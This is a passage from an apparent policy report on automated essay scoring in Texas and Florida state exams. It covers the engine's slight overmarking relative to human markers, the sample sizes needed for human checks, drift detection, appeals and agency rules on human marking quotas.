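Agreement within one point also doesn't show whether errors run high or low. A grader that scored every essay one point too high would still be within one point 100 percent of the time. In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reported a study in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. The researchers concluded that such tools are not reliable indicators of a student's performance.

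The Texas engine has much less of this problem, probably because Cambium trains it on human scores for each question. It scored essays slightly higher for ideas than people did in seven of the eight grades, but all its essay averages were within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human averages. The largest gap was on a third-grade reading question scored from 0 to 2, where people averaged 0.81 and the engine averaged 0.91.

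That gap is 0.13 standard deviations, just inside the limit of 0.15. After human markers had replaced some of the engine's scores, the average final score was 0.87. Across 342,123 answers, pupils received roughly 20,000 more points than they would have if people had marked every answer. A limit that is reasonable for comparing markers can still allow a noticeable shift in a state's results.

### Monitoring after launch

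The most important check, also recommended above for CHiL(L)Grader, is for people to mark a random sample of the answers that the engine would otherwise score alone. They should not see the engine's score, and two of them should mark each answer in part of the sample, so that the agency can separate the engine's errors from ordinary disagreement between markers.

The sample of answers marked by people must be large enough for each question. If the engine matches human markers 90 percent of the time, about 3,500 answers are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. In Texas, people mark a random sample of 30,000 to 47,000 answers per question. On the third-grade essay, this includes about 3,700 answers even from Black students, the smallest group the state reports. A programme with 20,000 candidates would have to mark about 15 percent of its answers to get the same precision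 for the whole group, and its estimates for any smaller group would be much less precise.

Sampling for human checks should continue throughout the exam period. Florida's plan allows humans to check either a random sample or a set number of the first answers to arrive. The Florida Department of Education acknowledges that the first answers are not representative and reveal only early problems.

To detect drift, the agency should compare the engine's average with the human average on the same answers each day. If it tracks only the engine's average, a change may just mean that stronger students took the test later. Texas reviews reports of this kind daily during the exam period.

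Human markers can also drift in how they apply the rubric, and an engine retrained on their latest scores will reproduce that drift. Florida's plan guards against this by requiring a retrained model to pass tests on held-out answers from both the original field test and the live exam. The field-test answers show whether the model still applies the rubric as Florida first interpreted it. Texas evaluated its retrained models on live answers, which can't reveal drift in the human scoring.

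Appeals can catch individual mistakes that a sample misses. The agency would also learn more about the engine from appeals if the markers who handle them rescored a random set of uncontested answers as well, without knowing which answers were contested. The share of scores raised in the random set would give a baseline for the contested answers. Lowered scores in that set would reveal overmarking, and the agency could count them without changing any student's result.

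### What the agencies require

Texas has the engine score all English-language answers first and sends at least 25 percent to people. Menchaca also puts the human share at a quarter in 2026. The Texas Education Agency's 2023 rules require the engine to agree with human markers as often as they agree with one another, and to produce a similar distribution of scores. Cambium's criteria are looser in practice because they allow agreement between the engine and human markers to be somewhat lower than agreement between humans.

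The 25 percent quota covers all human marking and does not fix the size of the random check. Cambium has considered using only the retrained scorer to flag answers, which would send fewer to human markers. It suggests making up the difference with either more low-confidence answers or a larger random sample. Marking more low-confidence answers would correct more scores, while a larger sample would measure the engine more precisely. Texas already has a large random sample, so low-confidence answers, particularly essays, would be a better use of the markers' time.

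Florida's 2023 plan doesn't fix the share of responses that humans score. Department staff approve the routing rules each year, and the scoring engine has to match human markers on exact scores, agreement beyond chance and average scores.

Cost limits how much human marking an agency will accept. A Texas spokesperson told Menchaca that marking the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.
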